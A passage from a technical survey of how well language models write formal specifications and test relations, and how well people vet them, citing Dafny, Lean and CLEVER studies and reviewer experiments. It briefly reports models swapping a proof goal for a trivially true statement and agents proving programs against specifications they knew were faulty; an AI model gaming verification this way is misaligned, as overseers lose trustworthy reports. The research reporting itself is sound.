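| Shortest path | 2.7 / 3.0 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 14.3 / 15.5 |
| Weather forecasting | 1.6 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 14.3 / 16.8 |
| Traffic lights | 1.6 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 2.1 | 13.3 / 16.9 |

The evaluator gave all 72 relations full marks for correctness, so that score can't be used to filter them. It also gave identities from school trigonometry full marks for novelty.

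At least one of the 72 is false. According to it, shortening a road that is not on the shortest path leaves the shortest path unchanged. Suppose the direct road from A to B has length 5, and the detour through C has two legs of length 3. The direct road is the shortest path. If the first leg of the detour shrinks from 3 to 1, the detour has a total length of 4 and becomes the shortest path.

The experts may have missed this too. They were supposed to give a 0 to any relation that violates the system's specification, and one 0 among eight relations limits the average to at most 2.625. Their average for the shortest-path program was 2.7, so at least one expert seems to have given the false relation some credit.

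The experts' correctness criterion deducted points for vague wording and for relations that merely restated what the function does, as well as for false relations, so their low scores elsewhere don't mean that most of the relations were false. One of the parking relations requires "appropriate adjustments" in strategy when the size of the vehicle changes, and it is hard to see how a parking system could violate that.

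Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, surveyed 93 studies and concluded that a *validity bottleneck* may partly replace the old bottleneck of writing relations. Models produce many plausible candidates, and somebody then has to find out which are true. In an early ChatGPT experiment covered by the survey, a large share of the candidates were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. The survey also reports a much better result for a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, where a model checked its own drafts and revised them after expert feedback. It recovered all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more, but this depended on experts spending time on the drafts.

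### False alarms

An invalid relation is unsound, so it flags correct answers as wrong. A relation's validity can depend on small details. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "good" to "excellent" in a review should not change the label. But if the program instead scored how positive the review is, the same change could rightly raise the score, and a relation requiring equal scores would flag correct behaviour.

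*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) attributes the problem to people having to guess, mine or crowd-source relations. It presents mathematical optimisation as a rare exception because theory there supplies provably valid relations. For example, loosening a limit in a cost-minimisation problem can never raise the lowest achievable cost.

Cho and colleagues measured how often a violated relation is a false alarm in tests of language models. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. About 18% of the tests violated their relation. The researchers inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Because they sampled evenly across relations, tasks and models, the rate in an ordinary list of violations could be higher or lower.

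The researchers found only one false alarm caused by a relation that made no sense for its input. The most common cause was a bad change to the input. Under one relation, a misspelling should not change the answer, but the software turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and the test would count the difference as a fault. Repeating the tests does not filter out the false alarms caused by bad inputs, because 46% of them recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

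These relations came from published papers, so people had in effect already vetted them. But a person can approve the relation "a misspelling should not change the answer" without knowing whether the machine's misspellings are reasonable.

The system in *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) writes relations for testing *LLM judges*, models that score other models' outputs. It separately checks whether a relation fits what the judge is meant to measure, whether the altered text makes the intended change, and whether the expected effect on the score applies to that particular text. A test counts only if it passes all three checks. Fit has to be checked for each judge, because adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage.

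For five kinds of judge, SANE used Claude Opus 5 to derive 108 distinct relations that passed the check for fit, while a comparable tool with a fixed, human-written library yielded seven. Models also did the checking, which Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to distrust, but human-labelled data provides some outside support. For judges that assess whether a text is faithful to its source, SANE's tests ranked 11 models much as the human-labelled data did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the fixed library.

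### Consistent and wrong

A valid relation may still catch few wrong answers. Cho and colleagues could count the misses because their datasets included a correct answer for each original input. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, while in another 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed. A single relation therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers.

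Part of this is an artefact of one dataset, which accepted only one answer to questions that had several. But the relations did no better on a task with clear-cut answers, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they missed nearly four in five wrong answers. Several relations together would catch more, but a model that misinterprets a question is likely to misinterpret its paraphrase in the same way.

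With forecasts, a trivial strategy goes a long way. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to everything. By my count, this forecaster passes seven of their ten checks. One that it fails is the rule for conditional probabilities,

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B),$$

because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The checks that this forecaster fails also tend to be more informative. Paleka and colleagues compared how badly models broke each relation with how inaccurate their forecasts were. On questions drawn from news articles, the three checks that the constant forecaster fails had the highest correlations with inaccuracy, from 0.63 to 0.75 on the researchers' main measure. The correlation for negation was −0.36, so models that broke that rule more tended, if anything, to be more accurate. On questions from prediction markets,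 the conditional rule had the highest correlation, at 0.92, but another of the three had a correlation of only 0.20. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

Consistency is an even weaker sign of accuracy once somebody optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent on particular checks. The forecasts improved on those checks, but they did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate.

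Yuan and colleagues had more success. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A mathematical adjustment that removed every inconsistency from the GPT-5.1 forecasts improved the score by 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every inconsistency, but made the score 4.0% worse. The best method was a small model that they trained to read the related forecasts together with the reasoning behind each one. It left some inconsistency but improved the score by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from evidence about the events and not from the relations between forecasts.

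## How can a machine test a proposed specification, and how do current models score?

A true specification can fail to rule out most wrong programs, just as a true relation between forecasts can fail to rule out most wrong forecasts. A forecast for 2035 can't be checked against the outcome until then, but someone can usually work out a program's correct output for a few small inputs. A machine can use these examples to check whether a draft specification accepts the correct outputs and estimate how many wrong ones it would also accept, before anyone reads the draft or writes the program.

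### The two scores

Start with a set $T$ of tests, each a pair $(i, o)$ of an input and its correct output. Write $\varphi(i, o)$ for the statement that the candidate specification accepts $o$ as an output for $i$. The candidate is sound on $T$ if

$$\varphi(i, o)\ \text{is true for every}\ (i, o) \in T.$$

To measure completeness, alter the correct outputs to get a set $M$ of mutants, pairs $(i, o')$ in which the output is wrong. The score is the share of them that the candidate rejects:

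$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\{(i, o') \in M : \varphi(i, o')\ \text{is false}\}|}{|M|}.$$

A candidate that accepts everything is sound on any set of tests, but its completeness is 0.

One example comes from a set of Dafny specifications that researchers had graded by hand. The task was to find the elements that two lists have in common, and GPT-4 wrote a postcondition with two parts:

1. If a value is in the result, then it is in both lists.
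2. No value appears twice in the result.

The graders labelled this specification "strong", their top grade. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, showed that it has a hole. Take the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], for which the right output is [2, 3], and six mutants of that output:

| Mutant | What is wrong with it | Original | With "if and only if" |
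|---|---|---|---|
| [] | 2 and 3 are missing | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | 3 is missing | accepts | rejects |
| [3] | 2 is missing | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | 4 is not in the first list | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | 2 appears twice | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | 1 is not in the second list | rejects | rejects |

The original specification rejects outputs that contain too much but accepts outputs that contain too little, so its completeness is 3/6, or 0.5. A function that always returned the empty list would satisfy it. Changing the first part to "a value is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists" fixes this, and the specification then rejects all six outputs.

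The score depends heavily on the choice of mutants. With only the last three rows, the flawed specification would have scored 1. A mutant can also be a correct answer. The output [3, 2] differs from the expected one, but the task leaves the order open, so accepting it is not an error. This is why Lahiri measures completeness as a fraction and does not require a score of 1.

The mutants can also be whole programs. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to each problem in a benchmark of short Python exercises and kept the wrong ones (*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, 2023). They argued that these resemble real bugs better than a correct program with one operator swapped. GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems, and these detected up to 81% of the buggy programs on average.

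Raising one score often lowers the other. One exercise is to write a function that replaces spaces in a text with underscores, and longer runs of spaces with a dash. When prompted for a full description, GPT-4 tried to cover all of this and got it wrong. When prompted for just one aspect, it wrote that the result contains no spaces, which is correct, but a function that always returns an empty text would also pass.

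### Testing by proof

A computer can evaluate a simple Python assertion by running it. Many Dafny specifications cannot run because they refer to all integers at once or to variables that exist only for the proof, so Lahiri's tool uses the verifier to evaluate them. It keeps the function's contract but replaces the function's code with a few lines that fix the inputs and return the known output. If Dafny can prove that this program meets the postcondition, the specification accepts the input-output pair. The tool then replaces the output with a mutant and counts the mutant as rejected if the proof fails.

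A failed proof doesn't show that a statement is false, because the verifier may have missed a proof that exists. Lahiri argues that failure is strong evidence of falsity here because the verifier has just proved the same statement with a different value in it.

Of the 153 graded specifications, the tool could handle 64. A large class of the others defeated its simple parser, and some needed proofs that Dafny could not find unaided. Each specification had three tests, with up to five mutants per test. The scores mostly agreed with the human grades, with "strong" specifications above 0.66 and "weak" ones below it. The disagreements turned out to be mostly the humans' mistakes:

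- At least three "strong" specifications were too weak. Besides the common-elements example, one was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept a million for the list [1, 2, 3].
- Three "strong" specifications failed the soundness check even though nothing was wrong with them. The people who prepared the tests had copied the expected outputs incorrectly, for example giving 25 as the cube of 5.

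So a soundness failure shows only that the specification and the test disagree, and somebody has to look at both.

### Testing by random search

This method needs a verifier that completes small proofs quickly. Lean completes fewer of them automatically than Dafny does. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found that even simple proofs took a lot of work in Lean. They instead used *property-based testing*, a technique that dates from 2000. The tester states a property, and a tool generates random inputs to look for one that violates it. Programmers normally use this to test code against a specification they trust, but it can also test the specification.

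Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, describe three checks for each test $(i, o)$:

- *Admissibility*: the input $i$ meets the precondition.
- *Soundness*: the output $o$ meets the postcondition.
- *Uniqueness*: no other output meets the postcondition for $i$.

The tool looks for a counterexample to each. In one case from Feng and colleagues, a program must check whether an array is a rotated sorted array. A draft postcondition required the array to have this property if the answer was "true". For [1, 2, 3] the right answer is "true", but the tool found that "false" also met the postcondition, which restricts only "true" answers. A program that always answered "false" would have passed. As in the common-elements example, the postcondition used a one-way "if" where the task needs "if and only if".

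Random outputs rarely expose subtle flaws, so the tool also makes small changes to the correct output. CLEVER, a published set of 161 problems in Lean, includes the task of converting a number to binary and putting "db" at both ends. For 0, the right output is "db0db", but the official specification also accepts "db/db". The specification turns each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The slash comes immediately before "0" in the code table, so the subtraction should give −1, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it gives 0. A random generator would almost never produce a text that begins and ends with "db", but changing one character of the correct output soon leads to the slash.

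Feng and Sergey tested the official specifications of problems from two hand-made Lean benchmarks. They flagged 18 of 104 problems from CLEVER and 13 of 188 from *Verina* (2025), about 10% in all. In one of them, a search function should return −1 for "not found", but the specification also allows −2, −3 and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 left the same gap in a postcondition that Faria and colleagues recorded.

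Testing found the 13 faults in *Verina* in nine minutes. Feng and colleagues also used an AI prover to compare the benchmark's specifications with newly generated ones, which took about eight hours and raised the total to 16. Across both benchmarks, 28 of the 34 faults were postconditions that were too weak. The benchmarks' creators acknowledged 33 of the 34 faults and were still reviewing the other one.

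The uniqueness check, like SpecAgent's double-call test, assumes there is only one right answer, so it flags a good specification for a program that may split a list into small and large elements in any order. Feng and colleagues had a model draft specifications for 188 *Verina* problems. In two of the drafts, the model added rules that were not in the task, such as how to break ties, to make the answer unique.

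Three other drafts were plainly wrong because each was too strict in an edge case that the tests didn't include. The model had written both the tests and the specification, and a model that overlooks an edge case in one may overlook it in the other. Testing caught only two of the seven faulty drafts that had passed a review by a language model.

### Specifications of real systems

Benchmark problems are mostly short functions with one output. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues examined the specifications of six real systems that others had already verified, including an encryption library from Amazon, a file system and a protocol that keeps the computers in a blockchain network in agreement. They found ten bugs in the specifications, at least one in every system. Each bug allowed, or could have allowed, an incorrect program to pass.

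Their simplest tool found the first hints of five bugs without running a verifier. It reads a contract and checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. The postcondition "The output is in ascending order" would trigger its most serious warning because it doesn't mention the input. In the encryption library, the postconditions covered only some parts of a complicated output, so an encryption function that always returned a single zero byte would have satisfied them.

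A second tool applies mutation to the specification and leaves the program alone. It needs a program with a finished proof, and works in four steps:

1. Make many small changes to the specification.
2. Discard any changed version that is equivalent to the original or weaker.
3. Discard any version that has become trivially true.
4. Rerun the whole proof with each remaining version.

If the proof still succeeds with a stricter specification, the original permits some behaviour that the program never shows. A person then has to decide whether the specification should permit it. In the file system, this check exposed a specification that would have accepted a program that always reports an error. Across all the experiments, the proof succeeded with 61 stricter versions, 13 of which ruled out only behaviour that the original was meant to permit. Tracking down the file-system bug took one to two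 hours, mostly spent understanding the system. For the largest specifications, the tool ran for about three hours on 21 servers.

For the remaining bugs, the researchers wrote small proofs about concrete cases by hand, much as a programmer writes tests. The blockchain protocol's specification includes a description of what an attacker can do. Unlike most parts of a specification, this description is dangerous when it is too strict, because the proof then assumes a weaker attacker and covers fewer attacks. The specification stopped the attacker from copying signatures out of certain messages, which a real attacker could do. When the researchers allowed this copying, the safety proof failed, because elsewhere the specification let the attacker use honest computers' signatures without having received them. The two errors had cancelled out, so the proof of the complete system had succeeded despite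 both.

### Specifications that say nothing

A specification is *vacuous* if every program satisfies it. This happens when no input can satisfy the precondition (say, "$n$ is above 5 and below 3"), which leaves nothing to check, or when every output satisfies the postcondition. The admissibility check catches an impossible precondition, provided the program should handle the test input. A completeness score of 0 indicates a postcondition that accepts every output.

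Vacuous conditions occur in practice. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain, whose specification was partly vacuous. Manual inspection had missed the problem. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found a flaw in the contract that allowed the same money to be spent twice.

Vacuity can also spoil the comparison of two specifications. CLEVER gives a model credit only if the model proves its specification $P$ equivalent to the official one, $Q$, in this sense:

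$$\forall f.\ \big(\forall x.\ P(f, x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\ Q(f, x)\big).$$

In words, a function $f$ satisfies $P$ on all inputs exactly when it satisfies $Q$ on all inputs. But if no function can satisfy either specification, both sides are false for every $f$, and the equivalence holds however much $P$ and $Q$ differ. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found two such cases among Claude's successful proofs. They suggest comparing $P$ and $Q$ separately for each $f$ and $x$, or requiring a working program for each specification.

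A model can also replace the statement it was supposed to prove with one that is trivially true. To catch this, *Agentic Proof and Property-Based Testing via Property-Templates in Data-Intensive Computing* (2026) counts a Lean proof that compiles as a success only if a person reads the file and confirms that it proves the intended property.

### How current models score

Three more sets of results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Sosso and colleagues ran three coding agents on all 161 CLEVER problems, which ask for a specification of a function described in prose. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues set a similar task in Rocq, using 164 exercises from the collection that CLEVER adapted. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues gave agents a Python program and asked for a complete Lean version with theorems about it.

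| Test | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Verina*, 2025 | Specification is sound and complete | o4-mini: 51.0% |
| *Verina* problems, Feng and colleagues | Specification matches the prose, by proof or inspection | 97.4% |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | Specification is a valid reading of the prose | Claude Opus 4.6: 98.8%; GPT-5.4: 93.2%; Kimi K2.5: 87.0% |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | Proved equivalent to the official specification | Claude Opus 4.6: 41.6%; GPT-5.4: 37.3%; Kimi K2.5: 28.6% |
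| Rocq exercises, Yang and colleagues | Provably accepts all correct outputs; no wrong output provably accepted | From 28.05% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) to 1.22% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| VeriBench, Miranda and colleagues | Model's rating of how well the theorems match human ones, from 0 to 1 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.156; GPT-5.4: 0.102; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.098 |

GPT-5.4, run in OpenAI's Codex agent, scored 93.2% on CLEVER and 0.102 on VeriBench, so most of the gap must come from the tasks and scoring methods rather than from differences between models.

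The 98.8% is the most generous figure in the table. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, got credit for a problem if any of three runs with different prompts produced a valid specification. It scored 91.3% with the simplest prompt alone. The agents also judged whether their own specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's output and found its reasoning reliable.

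The rate of proved equivalence is much lower mainly because of errors in the benchmark. The audit found 80 of the 161 official specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Random testing had flagged only 18 problems, so its 10% was far below the full error rate. Most of the errors were mistakes in writing Lean, and the most common was using "and" in place of "implies". For example, this mistake turns "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" into "the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty.

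On the 80 problems with sound official specifications, Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 and proved 65 equivalent to the official ones. Many of the remaining mismatches came from problem descriptions with more than one reasonable reading, most often about inputs at the edge of what the function should handle. The researchers then asked Claude to write a specification for every admissible reading of the 105 problems it had not matched in its second run. It wrote 290, and only 15 matched the official ones. A single official specification is therefore a poor measure of success on a task that starts from ordinary English.

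The Rocq scores are low for another reason. For each exercise, a model has to prove that the specification accepts every correct input–output pair, and there are about 756 of these on average. Yang and colleagues first tried this with specifications that experts had written and cross-reviewed, and even the best model completed all the proofs for only 50 of the 164 exercises. Gemini's own specifications passed on 46, and those also had to reject wrong outputs. The 28% score therefore seems to reflect how well models prove things in Rocq more than how well they write specifications.

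VeriBench scores are harder to interpret. The files from Codex and Claude Code always compiled, but when a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well their theorems matched the ones people had written for the same programs, the average was about 1. An agent that states different but equally true theorems would also get a low rating. The ratings are rough, too. In a separate check, another model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with those of five people, and a rank correlation of only about 0.38. Gemini's higher score came from a somewhat different set of tasks, and only about a fifth of its files compiled.

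Still, the low ratings probably reflect a real difficulty. CLEVER gives the model a function to specify and a slot for the specification. In VeriBench, the model must decide which properties of a program are worth stating, and Miranda and colleagues conclude that this is at least as big an obstacle as finding the proofs. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, 2026) uses a formal equivalence score instead of official specifications. Zeng also found that verifiable code was a serious challenge for the models tested on its 2,389 complex algorithmic problems.

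For short functions described in prose, models can already write specifications that compare well with published human ones. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, 5 of the 188 generated specifications departed from the intended meaning, compared with 16 of the 189 official ones. But these problems have been public for some time, and none requires specifying a system with many interacting parts.

### Do the properties find real bugs?

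A specification can score well on mutants and still miss the errors that programmers make. Endres and colleagues tested whether model-written postconditions catch such errors, using Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from large Java projects. Models wrote postconditions for the affected methods, and a bug counted as caught if a postcondition distinguished the buggy version from the repaired one.

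The postconditions caught 64 bugs. According to Lahiri, these were one in eight of the bugs in the benchmark and included some that Daikon had missed. One was in a method that reverses the direction of a line. Its comment described the result as "a new line with reversed direction", but the code kept only about ten digits of precision, which caused errors far from the origin. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring the new direction to equal the old one with its sign changed, which the buggy code violated.

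The experiment was easier than real use because the researchers had repaired versions of the buggy code. They could discard any postcondition that failed on both the buggy and repaired versions, because it was wrong. A programmer who has only the buggy version has to find out whether a failure is the fault of the code or the postcondition.

Coding agents can now do part of that investigation. In agentic property-based testing, an agent writes a general property, has a tool try it on many generated inputs, and looks into the failures. *The Specification Spectrum* notes that Anthropic is encouraging this use of agents. Even without an agent, random inputs can expose errors. One of CLEVER's official programs should list the largest number seen so far at each point in a list, but it starts with 0 as the largest. For [−5, −3] it returns [0, 0] instead of [−5, −3]. Feng and Sergey's tool found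 such an input within a few attempts.

The CLEVER audit gives some evidence on how far to trust an agent's bug reports. While trying to prove programs correct against the official specifications, the three agents could stop and report that a specification was wrong. They did so 44, 41 and 39 times, and every report concerned a problem that the audit had found faulty. But the reports covered only about half of the faulty problems. On most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. They did this more often when the flaw made the specification weaker.

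## How well do people tell right constraints from wrong ones?

People still have to find the faulty specifications that coding agents miss. Across several experiments, how well people judged constraints depended heavily on how much a machine helped them.

### With a checker

The most encouraging results are in Nimmer's *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (2002). The 41 participants he analysed were mostly computer science graduate students and averaged nearly 12 years of programming experience. Each worked on two of three small Java programs: a stack, a queue and a collection of disjoint sets. They had up to an hour per program to add enough constraints for ESC/Java, the checker that Houdini works with, to prove that neither the program nor the code calling it could crash.

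Some participants started almost from scratch, some had Houdini working in the background, and the rest received a program with Daikon's candidates already inserted. Nimmer deliberately made some sets of candidates poor by giving Daikon very few tests. In the worst set for the stack, only 54% of the candidates were correct.

No participant finished the queue program, which needed unusually complicated invariants. On the other two programs, participants succeeded 36% of the time without a tool and 71% of the time with either Daikon or Houdini. The poor drafts did not measurably slow anyone down or lead to more wrong annotations in the final versions, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

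In interviews afterwards, most participants who had used Daikon said its wrong suggestions were easy to remove. The checker simplified the task by warning about each annotation it could not prove, so participants only had to decide whether the annotation was false or the proof needed another annotation.

One false candidate did mislead some participants, who believed it was a rule and spent time trying to prove it. The candidate was that every parent in the disjoint-sets program's trees has a lower index than its child. This happened to be true in the smaller sets of tests and in the textbook diagrams that Nimmer had handed out.

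### Without a checker

Ten years later, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, ran a similar test with no checker. They recruited 11 graduate students and 20 undergraduates at two Korean universities, and one undergraduate dropped out. Each student received a printout of one Java class, either the stack from Nimmer's experiment, a matrix or a polynomial. The students first wrote five invariants of their own to get to know the code. The graduate students then had 60 minutes, and the undergraduates 35, to mark between 84 and 127 of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect.

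The researchers told the students to assume that the program was right, so the students only had to judge whether an invariant matched the code, without guessing what the programmer had intended. To determine which invariants were correct, the researchers ran 100,000 random tests and another 24 hours of testing with a second tool. Three of them then examined every invariant that the tests had not disproved.

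| Class and group | Correct invariants misjudged | Incorrect invariants misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Stack, graduates | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| Stack, undergraduates | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| Matrix, graduates | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Matrix, undergraduates | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Polynomial, graduates | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| Polynomial, undergraduates | 31.7% | 45.3% |

Each figure is an average over three to seven students. (The paper's introduction puts the top of the first range at 39.8%, but the detailed results support 31.7%.)

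The undergraduates' review of the stack invariants barely worked as a filter. They approved about 75% of the correct invariants, but also about 59% of the incorrect ones. About 65% of the candidates were correct before review, so at those rates about 70% of the approved ones would be correct.

Staats and colleagues had expected people to overlook false invariants. They were surprised by how many true ones the students rejected, because rejecting a true invariant should require imagining a counterexample that doesn't exist.

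The researchers looked for factors that explained performance, but no single factor, including grades, years of experience and the length of the invariant, had a correlation above 0.3 with it. The undergraduates did not do significantly better on the small stack than on the two larger classes. The researchers had also expected most invariants to be either obvious to everyone or hard for everyone, but many fell in between. They found no troublesome type of invariant that Daikon could stop producing.

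The false invariants that fooled more than 80% of the students all fail only in odd cases. The stack's `top` method returns the value on top. Daikon reported that `top` returns `null`, Java's marker for "nothing", exactly when the stack is empty. The code does return `null` for an empty stack, but a user can also push `null` onto the stack, and `top` will then return `null` even though the stack isn't empty.

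Another invariant looks undeniable but is wrong because of its notation. It stated that the array the matrix class stores equals the array it receives, but the comparison function in Daikon's invariant returns `false` if both arrays are `null`, so creating a matrix from `null` violates the invariant. The students had the function's definition on paper, but would have had to read it closely to notice this.

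### What such errors do to an approved set

Suppose a model drafts 100 constraints, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. A reviewer roughly typical of the students discards 20% of the right ones and keeps 40% of the wrong ones, leaving 64 right and 8 wrong. The review has cut the proportion of wrong constraints from 20% to 11%, but it has also discarded 16 right ones.

More generally, if $w$ is the share of candidates that are wrong, $k$ the share of wrong ones the reviewer keeps and $d$ the share of right ones the reviewer discards, the share of the approved set that is wrong is

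$$\frac{wk}{wk + (1-w)(1-d)}.$$

The outcome depends a lot on $w$, which varies widely. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, had experienced developers judge 499 Daikon invariants from seven large open-source projects. They found 32% valid, 43% invalid and 26% irrelevant to the method in question. Leaving out the irrelevant ones, 57 in 100 were wrong. At the other extreme, about 97% of SpecSyn's constraints were correct in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The same reviewer would have this effect on each batch:

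| Batch of 100 | Wrong ones kept | Right ones discarded | Share wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 8 | 16 | 11% |
| 43 right, 57 wrong | 23 | 9 | 40% |
| 97 right, 3 wrong | 1 | 19 | 2% |

In the last row, the reviewer removes about two wrong constraints and 19 right ones. A reviewer who knew that nearly all the candidates were right would probably reject fewer, but a review can make a good draft worse.

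Staats and colleagues consider keeping a wrong invariant worse than discarding a right one, because the wrong one later produces false alarms that waste people's time and erode their trust. For someone supervising an AI system, I think the reverse could easily be true, because if a true constraint is discarded, violations of it will raise no alarm.

A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. If two people had to approve each constraint and their errors were independent, they would keep only 3 wrong constraints from the first batch but reject 29 right ones. Their errors would not be independent, though, since most of the students made the same few mistakes.

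### Reading the notation

The students' invariants looked much like ordinary Java. For rules about how a system behaves over time, engineers often use *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which has a few special operators:

- $G(x)$: $x$ is always true.
- $F(x)$: $x$ is true at least once.
- $X(x)$: $x$ is true in the next state.
- $x\ U\ y$: $y$ becomes true at some point, and $x$ is true until then.

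The last one differs from everyday English. "The door stays locked until the train stops" doesn't imply that the train will ever stop, but the corresponding formula does.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL). Two members of the team became interested in these mistakes at a talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience caught an error in the speaker's introduction to LTL. The team surveyed three successive classes of a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. People made errors on all three tasks, and the researchers' errors were similar to the students'.

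Translating English into formulas was the most common source of mistakes. This favours having a model write the formula and a person read it, though vetting a formula takes more than being able to paraphrase it.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) summarises two older studies of Z, a specification language based on set theory. In one, students on a specification course were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations that the specification described only in part. In the other, computer scientists trained in Z often relied on everyday shortcuts instead of logic. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because it used the same words, and they reasoned less formally when a specification referred to real-world things. A short course helped people read Z but not interpret it correctly. Years of experience were the best predictor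 of accuracy.

### Judging what a specification permits

The students in the Staats experiment had to decide whether a constraint was true. Siu and colleagues tested whether people can tell if a specification rules out every bad result.

They used a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. A specification in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a relative of LTL with explicit times and quantities, limits the plans that blue may follow. For instance,

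$$G_{[0,30]}(d > 1)$$

means that $d$, say the distance to the nearest red player, stays above 1 from step 0 to step 30. For each specification and map, participants chose one of three answers:

1. Valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
2. Invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
3. Invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

The third case is underspecification. Suppose a specification requires blue to avoid the red players and reach the flag at some point. Many winning plans satisfy it, but so does a plan that doesn't win, in which blue reaches the flag and stays there.

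The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from formal methods research groups. Each answered 30 questions, and on average they got 45% right. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants leaned towards approval. They accepted specifications more often than they rejected them, even when the specification allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop there. They also reanalysed the LTL surveys by Greenman and colleagues and found a similar tendency, with people having more trouble recognising that a sequence of states violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

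Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to accuracy. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Each question showed the specification as a raw formula, an English version with one condition per line, or a decision tree. Participants said afterwards that they preferred the English, but they did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the low scores. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, although all were short, with at most 49 symbols.

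Specialists often assume that people can understand formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested this on anyone except the papers' own authors.

### Ratings tell less than tests

In many papers on specification tools, people rate the specifications instead of judging whether they are right. They usually rate model-written ones highly. In one comparison, 15 PhD students scored specifications for 15 short Java programs from 1 to 5. The model-written specifications, from SpecGen, averaged 4.54, close to the 4.83 for expert-written ones, while Daikon's and Houdini's averaged 2.32.

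Ma and colleagues repeated the exercise with C programs and 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language. The students rated how well each specification captured what a function was meant to do, without knowing which tool had produced it. The SpecSyn experiments also included a mechanical measure of quality, "coverage", which is the share of human-written constraints that the tool's constraints matched. This table compares coverage with the students' ratings. Preguss is a tool that focuses on preventing crashes.

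| Source | Constraints correct | Coverage | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | reference | reference | 3.95 |
| SpecSyn | 97% | 76% | 4.07 |
| SpecGen | 83% | 60% | 3.92 |
| Preguss | 94% | 31% | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec | 67% | 16% | 1.62 |

The readers clearly noticed when a specification was very weak. But their ratings of the top three were too close to tell apart, even though SpecGen missed about 40% of the human-written constraints and about one in six of the constraints it wrote was incorrect. The comparison isn't exact, because the ratings cover only 14 functions and the mechanical scores cover 50 programs. Ma and colleagues chose functions for which every tool had produced something, and the real differences may have been smaller on those functions.

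Still, a reader can rate a specification 4 out of 5 without checking every line, and a missing condition is easy to overlook. The graders who called GPT-4's common-elements specification "strong" made this mistake.

### Aids for reviewers

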